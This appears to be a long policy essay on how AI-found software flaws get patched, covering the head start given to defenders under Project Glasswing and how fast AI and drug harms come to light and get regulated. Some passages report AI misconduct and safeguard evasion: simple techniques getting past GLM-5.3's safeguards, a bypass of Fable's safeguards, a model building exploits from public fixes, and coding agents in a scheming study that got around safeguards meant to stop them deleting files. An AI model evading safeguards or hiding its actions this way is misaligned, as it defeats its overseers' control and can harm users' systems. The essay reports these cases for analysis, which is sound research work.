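Anthropic wrote that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. On that estimate, no single company could give defenders a long enough head start to secure all of it. At most, they could fix the most important software before others caught up.

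On 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those of high or critical severity). Fixing them was much slower, at least in open-source software. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

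Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers.

Organisations fixing their own code moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool built on one of Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though Anthropic did not say how many were serious. Anthropic said much of the difference in speed was because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

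### Who got access, and when

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, so even a small group of partners could protect many users. But it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and two hundred partners are at most 0.1% of that number.

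Organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June Anthropic released another model, Fable 5, to everyone but kept Mythos 5 restricted. Fable 5's safeguards were cautious enough to block some legitimate security work. OpenAI already had a similar system with two levels of access.

A government can also interrupt defenders' access. On 12 June, Amazon told the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic temporarily withdrew both products, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Defenders could lose their best tool this way in the middle of a repair.

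Anthropic later widened access again. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, and the expansion of a programme that lets vetted professionals use models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers of access this programme has had since 6 October. Glasswing's members are moving to the tier called Specialized Access. By then Anthropic was only vetting the people who used the capability with fewer safeguards, and had stopped trying to limit the capability itself to a small group.

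### A head start of about five months

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Ten weeks later, on 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to matching Mythos, and it released the weights about two weeks after that. The original Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of about 140 days, or a few weeks more if they had tried Mythos before April. Organisations that joined in June had less than three months, and those that first got access in October had none.

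*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It described this gap as preparation time for defenders. The actual head start fell within the 4-to-7-month range, although AISI had said that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

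Defenders would have had trouble predicting when their head start would end. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, performed significantly below the frontier. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) GLM-5.3 appeared a month later. Z.ai had made it by giving an existing model further training rather than training a new one from scratch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

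GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% at finding flaws, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, but 54.4% at exploiting them, against 78.0%. Closed models kept some of their lead in the ability that attackers need most. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

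Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also tried a head start, giving selected security partners access to its model while it held back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai admitted to having no control over how people used or modified the model afterwards, according to the article. Maintainers took about two weeks to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

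The inequality shows how quickly a queue can use up even five months. Suppose a maintainer gets every report on the first day (V = 0) and spends two weeks on each fix. If users need 45 days to install the fixes, roughly what the usual disclosure rules allow them, then k can be at most (140 − 45)/14, or about 6.8. The maintainer can therefore deal with at most six serious flaws in time.

Fast adoption of AI could help here if defenders are among the adopters. If AI tools cut each repair to two days, the same maintainer could fix 47 flaws. But with a head start as short as Z.ai's, faster repairs alone would achieve nothing, because users would still be installing the fixes a month after the model came out. If users also installed fixes within a week, the maintainer would have time to fix three flaws.

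### When a fix reveals the flaw

Publishing a software fix can also help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. Security researchers use the term "patch gap" for the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to develop attacks before users received those fixes. Their study for the research group Epoch AI covered six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The model developed a working attack in time for all six. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, despite about the same spending on computing. Ament and colleagues don't think this proves Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than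 defenders overall.

Both browsers now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend that developers release fixes sooner and keep them private until then. Keeping fixes private is harder for open-source projects, because their code is public.

Browsers tend to update themselves, but somebody often has to install the fixes for software that a company runs on its own servers. In September, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform on which companies store and build their code, one day after the flaw became public (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). A company that tested updates for a week before installing them would have been exposed for six days.

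In October, so many critical flaws came to light within about a week that people began to call the month "Black October". A leak revealed two of them in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, before fixes were ready (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). GitLab fixed another, which had the highest possible severity score and affected 12 years of releases (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists several more, including Linux flaws that someone posted in the wrong group chat.

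Leaks like these can remove defenders' head start on a particular flaw, however carefully AI companies guard their models. But a rise in disclosures doesn't by itself show that attackers are winning, because disclosures also rise when defenders search harder and find more old flaws.

### Why 217 fixes is probably too few

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find. On 2 November it listed 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, a security vendor, has a commercial interest in this debate, but took these figures from Anthropic's own records.

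The ledger probably understates the number of fixes. Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches, and maintainers may patch a flaw without announcing it. VulnCheck searched public records and found 442 published vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Vulnerabilities are usually published alongside a fix, though the PHP leak was an exception.

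The ledger also seems to leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own code. Its first total, 23,019, matched the number from Anthropic's open-source scan in May. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox outnumber all the fixes in the ledger.

Dividing the 217 fixes by the 37,966 findings gives a repair rate of about 0.6%. This rate is also misleading because most of the findings are candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has been asked to fix. The company said on 8 October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The ledger has public entries for 7,349 findings. Excluding 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports leaves about 5,300, of which maintainers had fixed about 4%.

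Some of the duplicates may be flaws that someone else has already found and fixed, which Anthropic's ledger doesn't count as fixes. VulnCheck argues that this is more likely when findings are left waiting. The delay also gives attackers time to find the flaws.

Still, the trend is poor. Between 8 September and 2 November the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most of the 90-day period had yet to pass, but by November that explanation no longer applied to flaws it had reported in the spring.

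To speed things up, Anthropic began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. This shifts work to maintainers, who were already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Six were real but minor, and nine still needed a decision. In its ledger, Anthropic claims that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are genuine, so either curl is unusual or much of the reports' quality depends on the checking that maintainers must now do.

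### Did the head start matter?

In April, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the launch a publicity exercise in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, but agreed the danger was real. He noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper public models. If attackers could already find the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview would have given defenders less time than Anthropic suggested. However, Aisle knew there was something to find, which makes a search much easier. Schneier also pointed out that finding a flaw to fix it is easier for AI than finding it and building an attack. He expected this advantage for defenders to shrink.

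By June, Schneier (2026) was more sceptical, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data", since almost none of the flaws had been patched and Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but this left outsiders unable to check its figures. The evidence on overall cyber capability is stronger, because AISI independently found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured.

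Others thought the head start was real but too short. In May, Lawfare argued that restricting such models to an approved group for 90 days "probably won't achieve as much as we'd like". A month later, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these capabilities from malicious users.

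The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that the head start was necessary. He argued in early autumn that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden collapse. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible change.

On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that. He still thought an exploit was only one step towards serious harm. For example, an attacker using the Firefox flaws would also have to get people to visit a malicious website.

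GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of his original claim because it came out after defenders had been patching for almost five months and was weaker than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. The lack of visible attacks in September might therefore mean that an open Mythos would have done little harm in April, or that the head start had worked. Neither that evidence nor October's disclosures could show which explanation is right.

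VulnCheck's exploitation figures leave the same uncertainty. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But defenders were supposed to fix these flaws before anyone attacked them, so a successful head start would also keep the number low. The figure also excludes attacks that nobody noticed and attacks on flaws that Anthropic hasn't published. It is still some evidence against the idea that attackers could readily have used every one of Anthropic's thousands of findings.

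Restricting a model can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a breach, the guardrails on leading American models stopped them from helping, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. For reasons like this, Lambert thinks open models provide some balance between attackers and defenders. A vetting system that admitted Hugging Face quickly would have solved its problem without giving the same help to everyone, but vetting hundreds of thousands of organisations takes time.

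Anthropic's rivals did not have to respect its head start, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since cited Mythos in arguing for binding rules. Such rules could lengthen the head start (H) if they covered every developer able to match the capability, but they would not shorten the queue of repairs.

### Dangers that nobody can patch

Anthropic expects similar decisions about other capabilities that can help both attackers and defenders. Its experience with Mythos is a poor guide to how long a head start in biology would last, and AISI says nobody can infer the gap in other fields from its cyber results.

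Releasing a model's weights would end a head start in biology just as irreversibly. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it compared. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards anyway.

However, an attacker with a working software exploit can use it at once against computers anywhere, while one with instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Defenders against biological attacks might therefore have some time left even after the model became public.

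Defenders against new pathogens would probably need a much longer head start than defenders of software. A software company can copy one fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, and the model that finds a flaw can often help write the patch. A vaccine has to go through trials, because a vaccination can't be reversed like a software update if it causes harm. Then manufacturers have to produce the doses, and health workers have to give them to people one at a time. Five months might be enough to begin testing a vaccine against a new pathogen, but probably not to vaccinate a country.

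## Learning from incidents: how far a fault spreads before it is fixed

Some faults get past tests, pilots and vetted defenders, and people discover them only when they cause harm. Learning from such an incident takes five steps, and each can stall:

1. The system harms someone. A crash is immediate, but other harms take years to develop.
2. Somebody notices. A doctor who finds one heart attack patient in the waiting room may blame a busy night rather than the triage tool. Automatic monitoring helps but misses a lot. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.
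3. Somebody traces the harm to its cause. This takes records of what the system received and did, and those records may be spread across a developer, a cloud provider and the company that sold the product.
4. Somebody reports it to people who can act. Companies may hesitate because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity.
5. Everyone who uses the system gets the remedy. A developer can replace a model on its own servers within hours, but it can't reach copies that people have downloaded.

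The order can vary. A hospital might report a suspicious pattern long before anyone knows the cause.

### Why aviation learns well

Commercial aviation is the usual model for this process. Manufacturers build a small number of aircraft types, and aircraft of the same type are nearly identical, so investigators can apply what they learn from one wreck to every other aircraft of that type. Investigators have legal powers to secure the wreckage, read the flight recorders and demand documents. Regulators can then order every airline to make a repair, or ground the whole fleet until the repair is made. Airlines also collect reports of near misses, which lets them fix many faults before anyone dies.

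Even so, it took two crashes to ground Boeing's 737 MAX. After the first killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018, the American regulator had airlines tell pilots how to respond to the fault, but let the aircraft keep flying. The second killed 157 people in Ethiopia the following March. Within days, regulators around the world had grounded the fleet of fewer than 400 aircraft. The United States kept it grounded for 20 months, and airlines coped because they had other aircraft.

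One advantage AI has over aviation is that copies of a model are identical and a developer that hosts the model can change them all at once, while mechanics have to visit every aircraft. But people use one model for thousands of different tasks, so a failure in a hospital may reveal little about what the model does in a bank. Outside fields such as transport, AI incidents have no investigators with powers comparable to those in aviation, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

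### How much use grows before the remedy

If use doubles every d months and a fault takes T months to fix, use grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in that time. The faulty triage tool took twelve months to fix, four of which passed before anyone saw the pattern.

| Use doubles every | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 1.3 times |
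| 6 months | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 2.5 times |

If ten hospitals use the tool when the fault first appears, the repair has to reach 14 hospitals at the slowest of these speeds and 160 at the fastest. The total harm differs less, because most of the new hospitals join near the end of the year. If harm is proportional to use, total harm over the year is about 4.5 times as great at the fastest speed as at the slowest.

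The last column gives the growth if regulators suspend the tool as soon as someone sees the pattern. At the fastest speed, 25 hospitals would have the fault rather than 160. The power to suspend a tool, like the power to ground a fleet, matters so much because it lets people stop the spread first and take their time over the repair. Suspension only works if the hospitals can manage without the tool.

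The share of American firms using AI has recently grown at a rate that implies doubling about every 17 months while adopters are still rare. Doubling can't continue for long, since adoption tends to follow an S-curve. But when a vendor changes the model for all its existing customers overnight, any new fault reaches them all at once.

The formula also treats the response time as fixed, although faster uptake can shorten part of it. Suppose a fault harms one user in N, and investigators need k cases before they notice it. They will notice after about kN people have used the system, however long that takes. With faster uptake, they notice sooner, and no more people have been exposed by then. But tracing the cause and agreeing on a remedy still take about as long, and faster uptake means more people are harmed during that time.

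### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

Fast uptake of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine exposed a rare harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause after six women developed a severe type of blood clot in the brain together with low platelet levels. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reports that more than 6.8 million doses had been given by then. Within 45 days of authorisation, the agencies had detected a harm seen in roughly one recipient in a million. At a tenth of the pace, it would have taken well over a year to give that many doses.

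Good monitoring mattered as much as speed. The FDA required vaccine providers to report serious adverse events, and government doctors checked the medical records. The combination of clots and low platelets was unusual enough to stand out, and doctors in Europe had already described similar cases after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Symptoms also appeared quickly, 6 to 13 days after vaccination in the first six cases.

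Use resumed ten days later with a warning. By then the agencies had confirmed 15 cases of the clotting syndrome (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*). Eventually, 39 people vaccinated before the pause developed it, and five of them died (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022, *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*). The six original cases were all clots in the brain, while the later count included clots elsewhere, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, when the agencies acted, some people had already had the injection but were not yet ill, or their doctors had not yet reported their cases, and fast uptake puts more people in that position.

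The pause was possible because Americans could get two other vaccines, but it had drawbacks. MacNeil and colleagues cite surveys in which willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% to 19%. They also estimate that resuming its use would prevent between 586 and 1,435 COVID-19 deaths over six months and cause about 26 clotting cases. People deciding whether to suspend a widely used AI system would face the same kind of trade-off, often with no alternative product available.

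### Five years of Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, was on the market from May 1999 to September 2004. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026), so a lack of users can't explain why it stayed on sale so long. Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but these are already common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the drug in any one case. The paper also cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported.

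Health records might have revealed the problem sooner. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared British patients' use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' earlier use, and found the danger in the first two years of data. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals were unusually high by January 2000, eight months after the drug's launch, and that the excess disappeared within a month of its withdrawal. But both studies looked back at a drug already known to be dangerous. Someone who noticed the rise at the time would have had many other explanations to consider.

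However, noticing the problem took up only a small part of the five years. Vioxx had been on sale for 13 months when the FDA received the results of a trial in June 2000. In that trial, 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on another painkiller, naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. A warning went onto the label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug after another trial in September 2004, 51 months after the FDA received the first trial's results. The FDA noted that the company had made this decision itself.

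David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, told the Senate that the 2002 change to Vioxx's label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His own study had given a more conservative figure of nearly 28,000. Graham was openly at odds with his managers, but even the lower figure is very large.

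Speed therefore explains only part of the difference between Vioxx and the vaccine. Both products reached millions of people, but the vaccine caused a rare and distinctive illness within days, and officials acted after six cases. Faster uptake of Vioxx would have done little to shorten the years of argument that followed the first trial, and far more people would have taken the drug in that time.

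### Which AI harms fast adoption reveals

Fast adoption is most useful for learning about sudden, visible harms, such as crashed computers or the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back within days. Many users run into the fault early and know that something has gone wrong. Authorities can then act quickly if they know whom to contact. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended all its autonomous driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this response to the small number of companies running such cars under government permits.

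If the harm is delayed, fast adoption mostly adds to the damage, because extra users, as in a pilot, barely make the first symptom appear any sooner. Suppose doctors who rely on an AI tool take two years to lose a skill, and use of the tool doubles every six months. By the time the first doctors show the loss, the tool will have 16 times as many users as when they started.

Thinly spread harms are harder to classify. A hiring tool might reject slightly too many qualified older applicants, and none of them could tell from a single rejection. More users would give statisticians more data, so fast adoption could help if someone collected it. But statisticians also need a comparison. If nearly every employer switched to the same tool within a year, the tool would have assessed almost all applicants, and researchers would have to compare them with older records from a different job market.

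An AI system may also conceal the harm itself. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for scheming in more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want. They found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. Some coding agents, for example, had got around safeguards meant to stop them deleting files. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing attention alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Growing use of agents might explain it.

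More users mean more chances to catch an AI system that hides its actions badly. They help much less if the system hides its actions well, because they then have nothing to report. In that case, fast adoption gives the system more work and more access while the number of reports stays low.

Even fast learning comes too late for the first victims of an irreversible harm, and it helps others only if someone can still prevent a repetition. Deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of people, are a mild example. Developers had copied the tools thousands of times before any authority tried to control them, and nobody can recall those copies. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months of their data. The exact date is uncertain because they used the popularity of deepfake software as a rough measure of its use.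 Platforms can still stop people from spreading fakes, even if nobody can prevent their creation. Abraham and colleagues also found that a clear fall in risk followed a policy TikTok introduced in August 2020, but not the broad government frameworks of 2022 to 2024.

### What developers have to report

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York uses the same definition. From 1 January 2027, New York will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

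The European Union's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Sidhu and colleagues list 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents.

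Shorter reporting deadlines make little difference to how far a slow-developing fault spreads. Even if use doubles every three months, it grows by only 12% in 15 days and 2% in 72 hours. The four months in which the hospital didn't notice the fault matter far more, and California's deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Faster reporting matters more in an emergency, but even three days may be too long. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think responders could need information within hours or minutes.

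The definition of an incident makes a bigger difference. California's covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody has been hurt. The triage tool would probably fall outside this definition even if patients died because of its ratings. The European definition includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly, so it could cover the triage tool, but it leaves out near misses.

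Reporting an incident to the authorities doesn't automatically warn other users. European providers must report serious incidents to regulators but not to the public, so if a tool failed at one hospital, other hospitals using it would depend on the regulator or the vendor to warn them. Confidentiality can be reasonable when publishing details would help attackers, but someone still has to tell the other hospitals what they need to know.

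The closest AI equivalent to grounding an aircraft fleet is still only a proposal for the United States. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests letting a government agency restrict the use of models already on the market in extreme cases, such as when an independent evaluation has found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might have to go to court first. This power would shorten the response more than any reporting deadline would, if people did not yet depend on the model.

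### What incident databases miss

Public databases are supposed to let everyone learn from failures that companies don't publicise. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three such databases and counted 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They compared 1,901 of these incidents with what the companies involved had told investors, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

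The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. These filings cover risks that matter to investors, so the omissions are not evidence that the companies broke the law. But they mean that thinly spread harms, which individual victims are least likely to notice, are also mostly missing from one of the few records that companies have to publish.

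The databases rely heavily on news reports, and journalists have little reason to cover minor or technical failures. Self-driving cars are a rare case where the resulting gap can be measured, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025 and found that the monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Companies reported at least one collision to the state every month, but the database had no self-driving incidents in more than half the months. Reports of the self-driving incidents in the database came an average of 170 days after the event, compared with a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021.

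Even a complete list of incidents would be hard to interpret without knowing how much people used the system. If use doubled every three months, incidents could rise 16-fold in a year even if each use was as safe as before. California also collects the number of miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate a rate. The number of self-driving incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while incidents per mile appeared to fall, though the fall could be due to chance. Most AI developers publish no comparable measure of use, so outsiders can't easily tell whether incidents are rising because a system has become more dangerous or because people are using it more.

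### What caused the Binance theft?

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*. Binance described a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool in its report, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

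Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that attackers had compromised engineers' computers for months before they used the company's AI tool to reach the systems that controlled its wallets. Unauthorised withdrawals then went on for nearly four hours. About $2.85 billion was later frozen, so even a fast response at that stage left more than half the money out of reach.

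Commentators disagree about what caused the hack. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees for "vibe coding", or letting AI write software with little checking. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The tracing company Elliptic, which followed the stolen money through 12,000 wallets, found no evidence that AI agents had made decisions, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

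These accounts could all be accurate, since a theft can have several causes, but each suggests a different remedy for other companies. If the interview was the main problem, they should train staff to recognise impostors. If careless programming was to blame, they should review code more strictly, and if the AI tool was the weak point, they should limit what their tools can reach. Aviation investigators would normally list all the contributing factors and make a recommendation for each. Here the most detailed account came from the victim, which has a reputation to protect. Binance has rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials, as Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, but this does not protect other companies whose AI tools have similar access.

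### Waiting for a warning disaster

Some people hope that a limited AI disaster will frighten governments into acting before a much larger one. The history of drug regulation gives this hope some support. Graham testified that Congress passed the 1938 law that basically created the FDA after a medicine made with antifreeze killed about 100 children. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects in an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 children overseas.

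The FDA had not approved thalidomide, so the United States could learn about the drug's harms from other countries before suffering the worst of them. Americans weren't using the AstraZeneca vaccine either, so the early reports about it also helped them. AI developers often release a model in most countries on the same day, so few countries can first see what happens elsewhere.

Vioxx is the main counterexample. Graham compared its toll to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years, yet it provoked less reaction than one month of such crashes would have. The deaths were scattered, and each looked like an ordinary heart attack. A disaster can therefore serve as a warning only if people can see it and agree on its cause. AI harms that are delayed, thinly spread or concealed may never meet those conditions, however many people they affect.

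A warning also has to come early enough for people to act on it. Suppose that accidents grow in proportion to use, and that the largest accident people could recover from is 100 times the size of the one that first alarms them. Use would then double about 6.6 times between the two accidents, which takes 13 years if it doubles every two years but only 20 months if it doubles every three months. By comparison, Vioxx stayed on sale for 51 months after the FDA received the first trial. There may be even less time than this estimate suggests, because a more capable model could cause a new kind of disaster without a smaller one coming first.

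Even a clear warning may lead to a weak response. The first 737 MAX crash was the kind of limited disaster that people hope will prompt action, and aviation is unusually good at learning from accidents, but regulators left the aircraft in service until the second crash.

Disasters probably lead to reform most effectively when the plans already exist. The bill that became the 1938 drug law had been before Congress in some form for about four years when the children died. Anthropic similarly argues that defences against biological and cyber attacks, such as stockpiles and surveillance systems, take years to build and "cannot be stood up in a crisis". To learn from an AI disaster, a government would already need to have investigators, access to developers' records and the power to suspend a model.

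## Regulation that follows the technology

Most detailed rules for a technology come after people have seen the harm it does. The historian of science David Collingridge explained in 1980 why this often fails. Early on, people can still change a technology easily, but they know too little about its harms to say what should change. By the time they know enough, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". His main example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now that the pollution is easy to measure, cars are hard to change.

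In Collingridge's dilemma, a technology becomes harder to control later because other technologies come to rely on it, so changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list features that he associated with technologies that are hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure. Data centres have most of these features, but a hospital that rents an AI triage tool deals with none of them. It could install the tool in weeks and still become dependent on it, because it could lose the nurses who would do triage without it. AI could therefore become entrenched with little visible construction, leaving people with less warning.

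Regulation also faces a pacing problem. Marchant (2011) argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technologies are developing ever faster while the legal mechanisms for overseeing them are, "if anything, slowing down". Some problems are governed by obsolete rules and others by none. A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but would still face Collingridge's problem of knowing what to forbid.

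Suppose it takes E months after release for evidence of harm to become convincing, and M months to turn a proposal into a rule that applies. If L is the adoption lag, waiting for evidence is safe only if

E + M < L

A legislature can save E by acting before the evidence arrives, but it may regulate the wrong thing, and laws become entrenched too. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon realised that about half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996.

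The historical record is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that rich countries cleaned up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. This worked because the pollutants were familiar and the damage did not suddenly become irreversible. Aviation and nuclear power also have good safety records, partly because fairly few organisations run them, and those organisations are competent and can build in several layers of protection. The article finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when its capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. By this account, a handful of AI developers should be easier to regulate than the thousands of hospitals and firms that use their models.

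### How long AI laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so negotiators had to add them. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and its first bans began to apply in February 2025, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

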